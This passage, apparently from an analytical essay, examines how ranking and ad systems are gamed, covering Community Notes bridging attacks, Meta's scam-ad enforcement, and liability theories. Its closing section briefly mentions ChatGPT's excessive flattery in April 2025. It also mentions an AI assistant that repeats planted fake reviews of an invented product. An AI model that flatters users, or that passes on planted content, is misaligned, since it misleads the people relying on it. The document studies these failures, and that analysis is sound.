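For an operator, choosing which users to trust about politics would be far more controversial than choosing seed websites. *Bridging* avoids that choice by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes to correct misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have since built similar systems.

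At first a note needed only a majority. As Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, recount, the platform switched to bridging in March 2022. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that user u is expected to give note n:

expected rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The average rating is μ, and iᵤ is how generously the user rates. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the political right. Their product is large when the user and the note are on the same side. The last term, iₙ, is the note's remaining support after the software accounts for shared viewpoint. X displays the note only if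 iₙ is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

The software learns all these numbers by finding the values that best reproduce past ratings, with a penalty for large values. The technique, called *matrix factorization*, comes from film recommenders, which use the viewpoint term to help predict what a person will like. Community Notes uses that term to discount support that comes from one side.

Suppose that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2 for everyone, and that raters sit at either −0.4 or +0.4 on the scale. Ninety raters on the left call a note helpful and ten on the right call it unhelpful. For a single note, the calculation amounts to drawing the line that best fits the ratings from left to right and reading off its height in the middle. This line runs from 1 on the left to 0 on the right and passes through 0.5 in the middle. Subtracting 0.2 gives iₙ = 0.3, so the note stays hidden despite 90% support.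 A different note that 70% of each side finds helpful gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and appears. (The penalty would lower both figures somewhat.)

Nine hundred more raters on the left wouldn't help the first note, because the line would still pass through the same two points. Bridging therefore removes most of the advantage of having many raters, which is what fake accounts usually provide.

There is decent evidence that Community Notes does some good. Selvam and colleagues cite studies in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts and increased people's trust in fact-checking. Several of them work on Community Notes, but other researchers did most of those studies. Bertani and colleagues found that the switch from majority voting reduced polarization in moderation.

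Notes that both political sides like can still be wrong, and an accurate note may never appear if it embarrasses one side. Bridging is also slow. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% counted as helpful and 88% still needed more ratings.

### Faking agreement

An adversary can't succeed through numbers alone but can try to imitate both sides. A user's place on the scale depends entirely on how they have rated other notes, so a group of accounts can build different rating histories and then support the same note, which the software would count as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues tested this in simulations on X's public data, not on the live system.

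The researchers simulated 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each, and the accounts ended up spread across most of the scale. They then calculated how many added ratings it would take to push recent notes over the threshold. Up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median needed fewer than ten, as did up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. No note with a score low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. The attack therefore works best on borderline notes, some of which may be good notes that haven't attracted enough raters yet.

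The study also found that rating a note "not helpful" can sometimes raise its score. If everyone who liked the note sits a little to the left, one harsh rating from someone much further left makes the fitted line steeper and therefore higher in the middle. The model in effect counts the far-left rater's dislike as evidence that people on the right would approve.

One estimate of the cost of manipulating a Community Note on X is $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each, since X requires a verified number. That estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The four-rating requirement hardly affects an attacker whose accounts are already on both sides, but the other two checks matter more to someone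 who reuses the same accounts on many notes. A note that appears on a popular post also attracts new ratings, which may soon lead X to remove it.

X added another defense because of this research. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it requested. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

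Adversaries can also try to hide good notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who marked down helpful notes that favored one side. Those notes disappeared completely once these raters made up about 20% of the total, while other notes were unaffected. This attack requires far more raters than the one with ten accounts, but it suppresses a whole category of notes rather than promoting a single note that was already close to the threshold. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) summarizes the simulations as showing that a coordinated 5–20% of raters can suppress the notes they target.

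According to the same paper, these weaknesses keep coming as a surprise because nobody has formally worked out what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to discover its properties by experiment. The properties of majority voting are well understood, although it doesn't resist fake voters.

### What the defenses cost

All these defenses make the system worse at something, and relying on seeds makes its results less relevant. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) studies this loss of relevance in rankings like PageRank. If the seeds are universities and newspapers, the best page about repairing an old sewing machine may rank badly because no seed has reason to link to it or to pages that lead to it. More seeds would reduce the problem, but each needs checking because a spammer could exploit a careless choice.

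Making Community Notes harder to exploit mostly makes it slower. X can raise the threshold for publishing a note or demand more ratings, and it has tightened its requirements over time. But a correction that appears two days after a false post has gone viral is not much use. However, *Needs More Ratings* reports that since late 2025 X has also run a second scoring model that allows it to publish notes with fewer ratings. The paper proposes going further, by publishing a note once it has the kind of support that was enough for earlier notes.

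Reputation systems almost always put newcomers at a disadvantage. If anyone can drop a bad reputation by opening a new account, a sensible system has to treat each new account as a possible returning cheat. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who showed that this distrust results from letting people replace their pseudonyms easily. An entry fee would deter repeat offenders, but it would also exclude people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick instead propose giving each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym per system, so that its record stays with them. Standard cryptography can do this without revealing who the person is, but someone still has to check that nobody gets two.

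The operator may also lose money, as Meta did when it penalized suspected scammers. Facebook lost no activity, however, when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. Still, an operator that judges each change by its effect on next month's engagement will tend to reject changes that reduce engagement at first, even if they would protect users later.

### Secret or public rules

Keeping the rules secret may make every signal harder to game, but Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems have little other protection. He compares this reliance on secrecy to cryptography before it became a science. Modern cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the method and keep only a key secret. Christiano proposes a reputation system with a proven guarantee against manipulation under very pessimistic assumptions, though large platforms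 still rely on a patchwork of defenses.

Community Notes is a good test of openness because X publishes both the code and the ratings, with a delay of 48 hours. An attacker can use them to predict how the system will score a note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that building such a predictor takes at most $20 and a few hours of computing. Secrecy would make the predictor harder to build, but openness also allowed outsiders to help find the flaw, which X fixed before they published.

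Secret rules also leak, because anyone can experiment and see which posts succeed or which pages an AI assistant cites. Full-time manipulators have the most time to experiment, so secrecy may hurt honest producers more than the manipulators it is aimed at.

An operator can also reveal part of its rule instead of all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies an operator that tells people the real rule is one of several possibilities and lets them guess which. This can discourage cheats, but it can also discourage people who deserve to pass and would have made the effort if they had known how little it took. Choosing the best set of possibilities to announce is NP-hard in general.

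I think X's use of requested ratings suggests a better way to decide what to publish and what to keep secret. X can publish exactly how the check works, and an attacker still won't know which contributors it will ask to rate a given note. That selection stays secret, like a cryptographic key. Few other signals have an equivalent. An operator that can't randomize who judges an item has a stronger case for withholding some details, at least about how it catches fake accounts, but a much weaker case for hiding what it rewards.

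## Finding and excluding adversaries

Operators also try to detect adversaries, check who they are and ban them. These measures do not change the objective, so a scam ad that gets past them can still win its auction. Operators also have to tell adversaries from honest users, and their mistakes harm either the honest users they wrongly ban or the people targeted by the adversaries they miss.

### The threshold for a ban

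Suppose software estimates that an advertiser is committing fraud with probability p. A wrongful ban does damage W, and a missed fraud does damage M. Banning the advertiser has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Banning is cheaper whenever p is above

t = W/(W + M)

If wrongly banning an honest advertiser is as bad as missing a fraudster, the operator should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. Meta's threshold of 95% is right if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. If its software accurately estimates a 90% chance of fraud for each of 100 advertisers, Meta bans none of them, sparing ten honest businesses but letting 90 fraudsters keep advertising.

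The right threshold for banning an advertiser depends on whose costs count. Suppose a wrongful ban costs Meta and the advertiser $1,900 in total, and a missed scammer costs Meta $100 in complaints and lost trust, after subtracting what the scammer pays for ads. The threshold is then a 95% probability that the advertiser is a scammer. If the scammer's victims lose $3,700 and their losses count too, the cost of a missed scammer rises to $3,800 and the threshold falls to one third.

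Meta hasn't published its own values for W and M. Horwitz reports that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while the scam ads with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. On those figures alone, missing a fraud costs Meta very little. Meta's director of global threat disruption, David Agranovich, argues that scams are "bad for business" because they undermine trust in the company and its ads (The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*).

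The formula also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing, but Meta can impose penalty bids instead. Suppose a penalty prevents half of a scammer's harm and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. A 95% threshold for bans then still implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times as bad as a missed fraud.

Caution is reasonable because a ban can cut a small business off from most of its customers, and the software's estimates may be wrong. If only 80% of the advertisers it rates 95% likely to be fraudsters actually are, one in five of those bans falls on an honest business. But unreliable estimates are a better reason to have people review the doubtful cases than to let the ads run in the meantime.

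### Detecting coordinated accounts

One fake account can look ordinary, so detectors often search for groups of accounts that behave alike. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021), Diogo Pacheco and colleagues described a general method for finding such groups. Software lists what each account did, such as which links it shared or when it posted, and connects accounts whose lists are unusually similar. It then drops the weak connections and examines the groups that remain.

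Similar behavior can be strong evidence. Suppose a real user has a one in 1,000 chance of liking a particular small page on a particular day. If two users act independently, the chance that the second likes the same three pages as the first on the same three days is one in a billion. A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could still be innocent. Two fans of a singer might like the same pages on the same days because they read the same announcements.

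In 2014, Qiang Cao and colleagues described SynchroTrap, a system Facebook and Instagram used to group accounts that repeatedly took the same actions at about the same times. It found more than two million malicious accounts in a month. Attackers find it hard to avoid such patterns because they have a limited number of devices and network addresses, and because customers who have paid for likes want them soon.

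Even a good detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of the real accounts. It flags 900,000 fakes and 990,000 real accounts, so more than half of the accounts it flags are real. For 95% of flagged accounts to be fake, it could wrongly flag only about one real account in 2,100.

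Researchers seldom know a detector's true error rate, because they mostly test detectors on accounts that have already been caught. People aren't a reliable check either. Stefano Cresci and colleagues reported in 2017 that human annotators recognized 91% of older spam bots on Twitter but only 24% of a newer kind. Tang and colleagues found that checking the content of paid articles wasn't enough on its own, but their search for coordinated accounts still included some ordinary ones.

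Adversaries adapt by spreading their actions over time, rewording their posts and giving each account some unrelated activity. With language models, rewording takes almost no effort. The other two tactics reduce how much manipulation each account can deliver. For example, an account that uses nine of every ten likes as camouflage delivers only a tenth as many paid likes. A detector can therefore make manipulation less profitable even if it misses many of the accounts.

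The European Commission preliminarily found in December 2026 that Meta had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, often automatically. It suggested, among other things, that Meta exchange warnings about suspicious content with banks. That could help a lot, because a bank may see the theft itself, while Meta often sees only the click before it.

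### Limits on lost revenue

Even after Meta identifies a likely fraudster, concern about lost revenue can still affect how it responds. According to Horwitz, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge told staff that this limit included revenue lost from harmless ads they blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

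An advertiser that is 99% likely to be a fraudster is well above the probability threshold for a ban, but banning it still uses up part of the revenue limit, and banning the biggest fraudsters uses up the most. The $135 million limit is just under 4% of what Meta's higher-risk scam ads brought in every six months.

The team could probably have removed more than 4% of those ads, because another ad replaces each one removed. In the earlier auction example, Meta lost only $5 of its $20 when an honest advertiser replaced the scammer who bid $30. At that rate, the team could have removed $540 million of scam ads, or about 15%, within a $135 million limit.

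Meta aimed to cut scams and banned goods from 10.1% of revenue to 7.3% by the end of 2025. This target somewhat supports Stone's account, because it is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of 0.15% unless other ads replaced nearly all of the lost income.

Staff did treat revenue as a constraint in at least one case. In May 2025 they found that 800 Chinese ad accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection through Meta's partner agencies. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and another replied that it wouldn't because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth didn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final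 and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### Strikes and user reports

Meta's rules on repeat offenses were lenient too. In 2024 the company would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without losing access.

Eight flags against an advertiser are strong evidence of fraud if the flags are reasonably reliable. Suppose 10% of advertisers are fraudsters, and a fraudster is five times as likely as an honest advertiser to get each flag. The chance that an advertiser is a fraudster is 36% after one flag, 93% after three and almost 99% after four. These figures assume that the flags are independent. If the software misunderstands one phrase that an honest advertiser uses in eight ads, the eight flags amount to a single piece of evidence.

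A large advertiser should be allowed more flags, since a company with 100,000 honest ads will get more mistaken flags than a company with 100. But Meta could account for this by measuring flags as a share of all the company's ads. Allowing big spenders 500 strikes lets the largest fraudsters collect the most strikes before Meta acts.

Reports from users could have supplied more evidence. In 2023, users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters' messages. Meta mishandled 96% of them, and its staff hoped only to reduce that share to 75%. The Canadian air force recruiter whose account a thief had taken over estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it acted.

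In 2025 a Meta employee began naming a weekly "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Horwitz checked five of the named accounts and found two still active more than six months later. Meta has a good reason not to ban advertisers over a few reports, because adversaries could then get honest competitors banned by reporting them, but that doesn't explain leaving the most reported advertisers unchecked for six months.

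### The enforcement team in China

The best before-and-after evidence on enforcement comes from Meta's business in China, where companies can use Facebook to advertise only to people abroad. In 2024 Meta created a team with stronger enforcement tools, and in the second half of the year the share of its Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

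An internal document attributed the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Stone replied that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary. He said Mark Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. He also said Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them.

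Meta made other changes at about the same time. It had stopped approving new Chinese ad agencies in 2023. It lifted that freeze after the change of strategy in 2024, then reimposed it late that year after finding that half of the new agencies' advertising broke its rules. It also shelved other measures that had worked in tests. In early 2025 it began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads, which should have reduced the problem if it had any effect.

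The new agencies probably explain only a small part of the rebound. Their ads were worth $240 million a year in late 2024, so the half that broke the rules came to $120 million. The rebound from 9% to 16% of Meta's $18.4 billion in Chinese revenue comes to about $1.3 billion. The agencies could have grown by mid-2025, but they would have needed to grow roughly tenfold to account for the whole increase.

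The share of banned ads can also rise when honest companies advertise less. In 2024 the retailers Temu and Shein, which Meta did not consider part of its fraud problem, spent a combined $17 million a day, about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. Both cut their American advertising in spring 2025 as US tariffs rose. But even if both had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to only about 14%.

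Weaker enforcement is therefore the most likely main cause of the rebound. The evidence is limited because there was no comparison group and Meta itself decided which ads counted as banned. Horwitz also couldn't learn which measures Meta had shelved, so their effect can't be separated from the team's.

In February 2025, Meta's managers gave up on reducing harmful ads from China to the level of other countries and decided instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was part of focusing resources on the most serious harms worldwide.

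### Advertiser verification

A person can buy most ads on Meta's platforms with only an account, and Meta may never check the name and birthdate on it. *Advertiser verification* requires advertisers to prove their identity before they can buy ads. A 2022 analysis found that 70% of Meta's newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. Stone said that Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are opened.

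The most detailed evidence on compulsory verification comes from Taiwan, which first required it for financial advertisers and then, in 2024, for all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that each unverified scam ad could bring a $180,000 fine, and calculated that ignoring the rule would cost more than Meta's entire profit in Taiwan. Meta complied, and the actual fines in 2025 came to about $590,000 for four violations.

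In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported that over the following year, investment scams fell by 96% and ads that impersonated someone fell by 94%. Those figures cover only two kinds of scam, and the government had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own software and collecting reports from the public. Meta's figure is probably a better guide to the immediate effect of verification alone.

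Verifying advertisers in one country can move scam ads to another, as happened when Taiwan's rule took effect. Meta's staff concluded that the company would mostly be relocating scams unless it verified advertisers everywhere. Scammers can also avoid targeting countries that require verification. When Horwitz set up his test ads, he could not target Taiwan or Singapore without verification, so he chose other places.

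Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or almost $8 billion at 2024 levels. Some of the lost revenue would come from scammers, whom verification is meant to exclude. The rest would come from honest businesses that don't bother with the paperwork. Staff estimated that Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but canceled the announcement.

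Instead, Meta has extended verification to advertisers it considers risky. In Thailand, for example, selected advertisers must verify who benefits from their ads and who pays for them, even if the campaign is global and only partly aimed at Thailand (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). According to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), verified advertisers bring in 70% of its ad revenue, and it wants to raise this to 90% by the end of 2026. The rest would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop.

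Ten percent of revenue is about as much as Meta once estimated it earned from scams and banned goods, so the plan depends on Meta recognizing which advertisers are low-risk without checking who they are. Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, though a share of advertisers isn't directly comparable with a share of revenue.

A small test in Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) suggests that local rules affect whether Meta blocks scam ads. A reporter submitted an ad promising 10% weekly returns in Britain and Australia without ticking the box that declares a financial ad. The ad ran in Britain, where Meta faced no fine for scam ads. In Australia, where fines can reach A$50 million, Meta blocked it and asked for proof of authorization. Meta attributed the block to improvements in its Australian process. One ad per country is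 weak evidence, but Meta evidently had a system that could recognize the ad.

Regulators also need a way to tell whether enforcement is working, and Meta exploited the proxy that Japanese officials used. In 2024, the officials were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scams, and Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found. By the end they were going days without finding any. Stone said, correctly, that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. But scam ads that didn't match those searches could keep running, so the search results improved more than the platform did.

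### Rented accounts

Verification fails if a scammer can advertise through someone else's account. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies. These agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, which find the advertisers. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business concluded that "purchasing accounts is trivially easy". It also found that advertisers used stolen accounts, and that AI tools could fake the documents Meta might request as proof of identity.

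Horwitz rented his accounts for $30 or less each, paid in cryptocurrency. They belonged to networks run by Meta-authorized agencies, including GatherOne. Flagged ads from such accounts get human review instead of immediate removal, and that review can take days. Yinolink, an official partner, advertised an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with ordinary agents.

In April 2026 Meta updated its rule against putting several advertisers in the same ad account unless they meet Meta's conditions or Meta approves (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). Separate accounts make it easier to see who is responsible for which ads, but the rule wouldn't by itself stop an agency from renting a whole account to one fraudster.

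GatherOne was still placing banned ads months after Horwitz's test. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* connected it to thousands of ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people. Purnell (2026), in *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*, puts the number at about 7,600. An advertiser verification policy can't do much unless the operator also enforces it on agencies.

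### When removed adversaries come back

A ban stops a determined scammer only until he gets another account. Bans deter scammers if a replacement costs more than an account earns before Meta closes it. Suppose a rented account costs $30 and makes $50 a day. Meta would have to close it within about 14 hours to make the business unprofitable. If strict identity checks raised the price to $500, closing it within ten days would be enough. Verification and detection therefore work better together, and leaving flagged ads running for days during review undermines both.

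Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee, argues that without a way to identify repeat offenders, "bad guys can just tweak their evasion settings and try again" (PPC Land). In May 2025, Meta's staff likewise predicted that the money from the accounts they proposed to close would probably return through other accounts. Google suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, about three times as many as the year before. The increase could reflect better detection or the same people returning more often, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

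The supply of adversaries is limited, however. Meta noticed that scams on its platforms decline worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October. If others were ready to take over whenever a group of scammers stopped, the holiday would make little difference. A week may be too short for newcomers to set up, but the special team's results in China lasted longer.

Recent searches of Meta's ads also found many known offenders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked for illegal financial ads, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, for ads for nudify apps.

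| Search | Banned ads found | Share from known offenders |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, one week in November 2025 (Reuters) | 1,052 | 56% already reported to Meta |
| FCA, April 2026 (FCA) | 1,267 | 66% already on the FCA's warning list |
| Nudify apps, February to September 2026 (Mantzarlis) | 11,336 | At least 52% for websites or publishers already reported to Meta |

Investigators tend to look first where they have found offenders before, so these shares may be higher than those for banned ads in general. Meta told Mantzarlis that criminals were changing their tactics to get around its moderation. That may explain the newcomers, but at least half of the nudify ads involved a website or publisher that Meta had already heard about. Checking new ads against those reports would have caught them without estimating the probability of fraud. Some of the advertisers would have returned under new names,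 but each new name would have taken time and money.

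## Misuse, misspecification and moral responsibility

Most exploitation of ranking and ad systems is partly misuse and partly misspecification. What happens after operators ban scammers helps to show how much of each is present. If others take their place, the main problem seems to be the reward for scamming, but if the harm ends, the main problem was the people banned.

### Two tests

The *replacement test* is whether another adversary would soon do the same thing for the same reward if the first were removed. It adapts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question of whether changing one party's behavior would change the risk. Where it would not, they compare the situation to an avalanche, for which it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

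The *no-adversary test* is whether the objective would produce similar harm if nobody exploited it. ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 is a clear case where it would, because honest users' votes were probably enough to cause the flattery.

| Case | Would another adversary soon take over? | Similar harm with no adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads | Mostly yes | No |
| The invented wristband | Yes | Rarely |
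| Parties turning negative on Facebook | Yes | Yes |
| Fake ratings | Depends on the motive | Mostly no |

By each test, the parties' case is mostly misspecification. If one party had stopped attacking its opponents, its rivals would have kept attacking theirs to get the same attention. Even without party strategists, ordinary people arguing sincerely would have pushed hostile posts up the feed.

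The tests give conflicting results for scam ads. Nobody would lose money to a scam if there were no scammers, but the system doesn't depend on any particular scammer. The drop in scams during China's Golden Week also suggests that when some scammers stop, others don't fully replace them. When the tests conflict like this, the operator needs measures that affect every adversary, such as making exploitation more expensive or less rewarding.

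The wristband case gives a similar result. The man who invented the wristband was helping a television program, but many vendors sell the same service to real companies. Without an adversary, an assistant might still repeat a joke or an honest mistake from a single page, but it would be very unlikely to find eight "expert reviews" of a product that doesn't exist.

Whether fake ratings are plain misuse depends on who posts them. If a site bans a seller who buys ratings, a competitor may buy some to get the same place in the rankings. But if a man posts fake ratings because he hates one novelist, that is plain misuse, and banning him solves the problem because probably nobody will replace him.

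Even when an adversary is hard to replace, the system's objective can also do harm without it. Myanmar's army had its own reasons for spreading hatred of the Rohingya, but ordinary users posted hatred too, and Facebook's ranking may have promoted their posts. If it did, removing the army's accounts earlier would have prevented only part of the harm.

Both tests concern events that didn't happen, so their results are estimates. They also don't settle who is to blame. A scammer is still a thief even if others would have taken their place, and an operator can't excuse a harmful objective by pointing out that competitors use the same one.

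### Grounds for holding someone responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person helped cause the outcome, could have known about it and was free to act differently. Arguments about operators also appeal to intention, profit and the power to prevent harm.

Intention is mainly a reason to blame the adversary, because the scammer means to take people's money while the operator means to sell ads. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that nobody can identify one in many cases of algorithmic curation.

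But people can be at fault without intending harm. In the comments under Krueger's post, Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the word doesn't apply to them. That is a good reason to judge operators by what they knew and could have done rather than how careful they felt.

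Systems can contribute to a wrong to different degrees. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that people can be complicit in wrongs by providing a space where others will foreseeably commit them, and that platforms have an especially stringent duty not to amplify wrongful speech. On this view, recommending a wrongful post is worse than storing it. An assistant that recommends the fake wristband probably contributes more than a search engine that lists the page, because the assistant puts the claim into its answer. Ad software that writes false promises for an investment scheme contributes even more.

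An operator can foresee exploitation before seeing evidence of it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, writes that executives can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake even if they didn't foresee that particular one, because any competent official should expect common patterns of fault and take reasonable precautions. The same standard seems fair for misconduct by outsiders. Anyone running a ratings site should expect fake users, since researchers described the attack in 2004.

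Actual knowledge of a harm is a stronger ground for holding a company responsible than foreseeability. Facebook might have claimed in 2018 that it hadn't expected its new formula to change how political parties campaigned, but it couldn't claim that after its own researchers reported the parties' complaints in April 2019.

Profiting from misuse is, by itself, a weak reason to hold an operator responsible for it. A phone company earns money from fraudsters' calls, and few people would blame it for each call. But profit gives an operator a reason to tolerate harm, as well as money to prevent it. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out that bad actors can be profitable for a platform even if they buy no ads, because they add to the audience that advertisers pay for and may post material that keeps other users engaged.

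The power to prevent harm matters because it makes little sense to blame someone for a result they couldn't have changed. Spier and Van Loo would ask which precautions an operator could take, rather than which it has taken, since otherwise doing nothing could become a defense. They suggest that the more an operator's algorithms decide who sees what, the cheaper it should be to build safety into those decisions.

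### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi centered his 1970 theory of liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. He argued that this party should be responsible for the harm.

If a million people who saw a scam ad each spent a minute checking it, they would spend almost 17,000 hours in total. A trained reviewer who spent ten minutes on it could check it for all of them.

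The scammer could avoid the harm even more cheaply by not placing the ad. But Spier and Van Loo explain that bad actors online are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage they do, so the threat of liability doesn't deter them. The operator may then be the cheapest avoider that the law can reach.

In *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse*, Edelman (2010) examined whether the rules on online fraud assign responsibility to those best placed to act. Anya Schiffrin and Joseph Stiglitz argue in The Point's *Why Meta should shoulder the burden of stopping deep fake adverts* (2026) that Meta is often best placed to act, because it collects complaints, sees patterns across many accounts and controls how scams spread.

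The International Center for Law & Economics argues instead that social media users are usually the least-cost avoiders, although platforms are sometimes better placed. This is plausible for users who dislike political arguments and can mute them, but much less so for victims of scams, which work by preventing them from recognizing the danger. Sometimes the least-cost avoider is another company, such as a bank that can stop a suspicious payment.

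For the political parties, the replacement test helps to identify who could most easily prevent the harm. A party that stopped attacking its opponents would lose attention to rivals who continued, and voters would still see plenty of attacks. Facebook could reduce the reward for attacks for all the parties at once by changing a weight in its ranking system.

### The Hand formula

Even the cheapest avoider doesn't have to take every possible precaution. Judge Learned Hand set out a way to decide which ones are required in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution makes someone liable if

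B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a precaution would prevent only some of the harm, the useful comparison is between its burden and the loss it would prevent.

Suppose an operator receives 100,000 new investment ads a month, and 2% of them are scams that would each cost victims $2,000. Human review of every ad costs $5 per ad, delays honest advertisers at a cost of $3 each, and catches half the scams.

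- Burden: 100,000 × $5 + 98,000 × $3 = $794,000
- Loss prevented: 1,000 × $2,000 = $2,000,000

Skipping the checks is therefore negligent. If only 0.2% of the ads were scams, the checks would prevent $200,000 of losses at a cost of about $799,000, and the operator could reasonably skip them. But it might still have to check the riskiest ads. If its software could pick out 10,000 ads that included 160 of the 200 scams, checking only those 10,000 would cost about $80,000 and prevent $160,000 of losses.

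I would leave the operator's lost income from scammers out of the burden, because that money ultimately comes from their victims.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) objects to comparing only total costs and total losses. In the 1970s Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto would cost $137 million across all the cars and prevent only $49.5 million of losses from explosions. The jury found Ford negligent anyway. Atiq would first compare the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person, and argues that this comparison favored the safety feature.

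Atiq's method supports careful review of ads more clearly than it supports automatic bans. Review may delay an honest advertiser by a day, which is minor compared with a pensioner's risk of losing her savings. A wrongful ban can close a family's shop, and that harm is not minor compared with the same risk.

### When someone else commits the crime

An operator can reply that the scammer committed the crime. Robertson thinks the "man in the street" might well hold a mugger responsible rather than someone who was "merely" negligent (*Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*). Defendants in such cases argue that they had no duty to protect another person and that the criminal's act breaks the causal link between their carelessness and the harm.

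The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, limits the argument about causation. Under Section 449, if the likelihood that someone will act in a certain way is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", that person's act doesn't excuse the negligent party, even if it is a crime. For example, if leaving a door unlocked is negligent because a robber might come in, a robbery doesn't excuse the person who left it unlocked.

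The Supreme Court of Michigan used similar reasoning in *Johnston v. Harris* (1972). An elderly tenant was returning to his Detroit apartment building one evening in 1965 when a robber attacked him from its poorly lit, unlocked entrance. The court held that a landlord could be liable in such circumstances and ordered a new trial.

Justice Thomas E. Brennan dissented, arguing that public safety is the government's responsibility. He said the decision would make owners in high-crime areas pay for locks, lights and guards, although they already paid taxes for protection and were also victims of crime.

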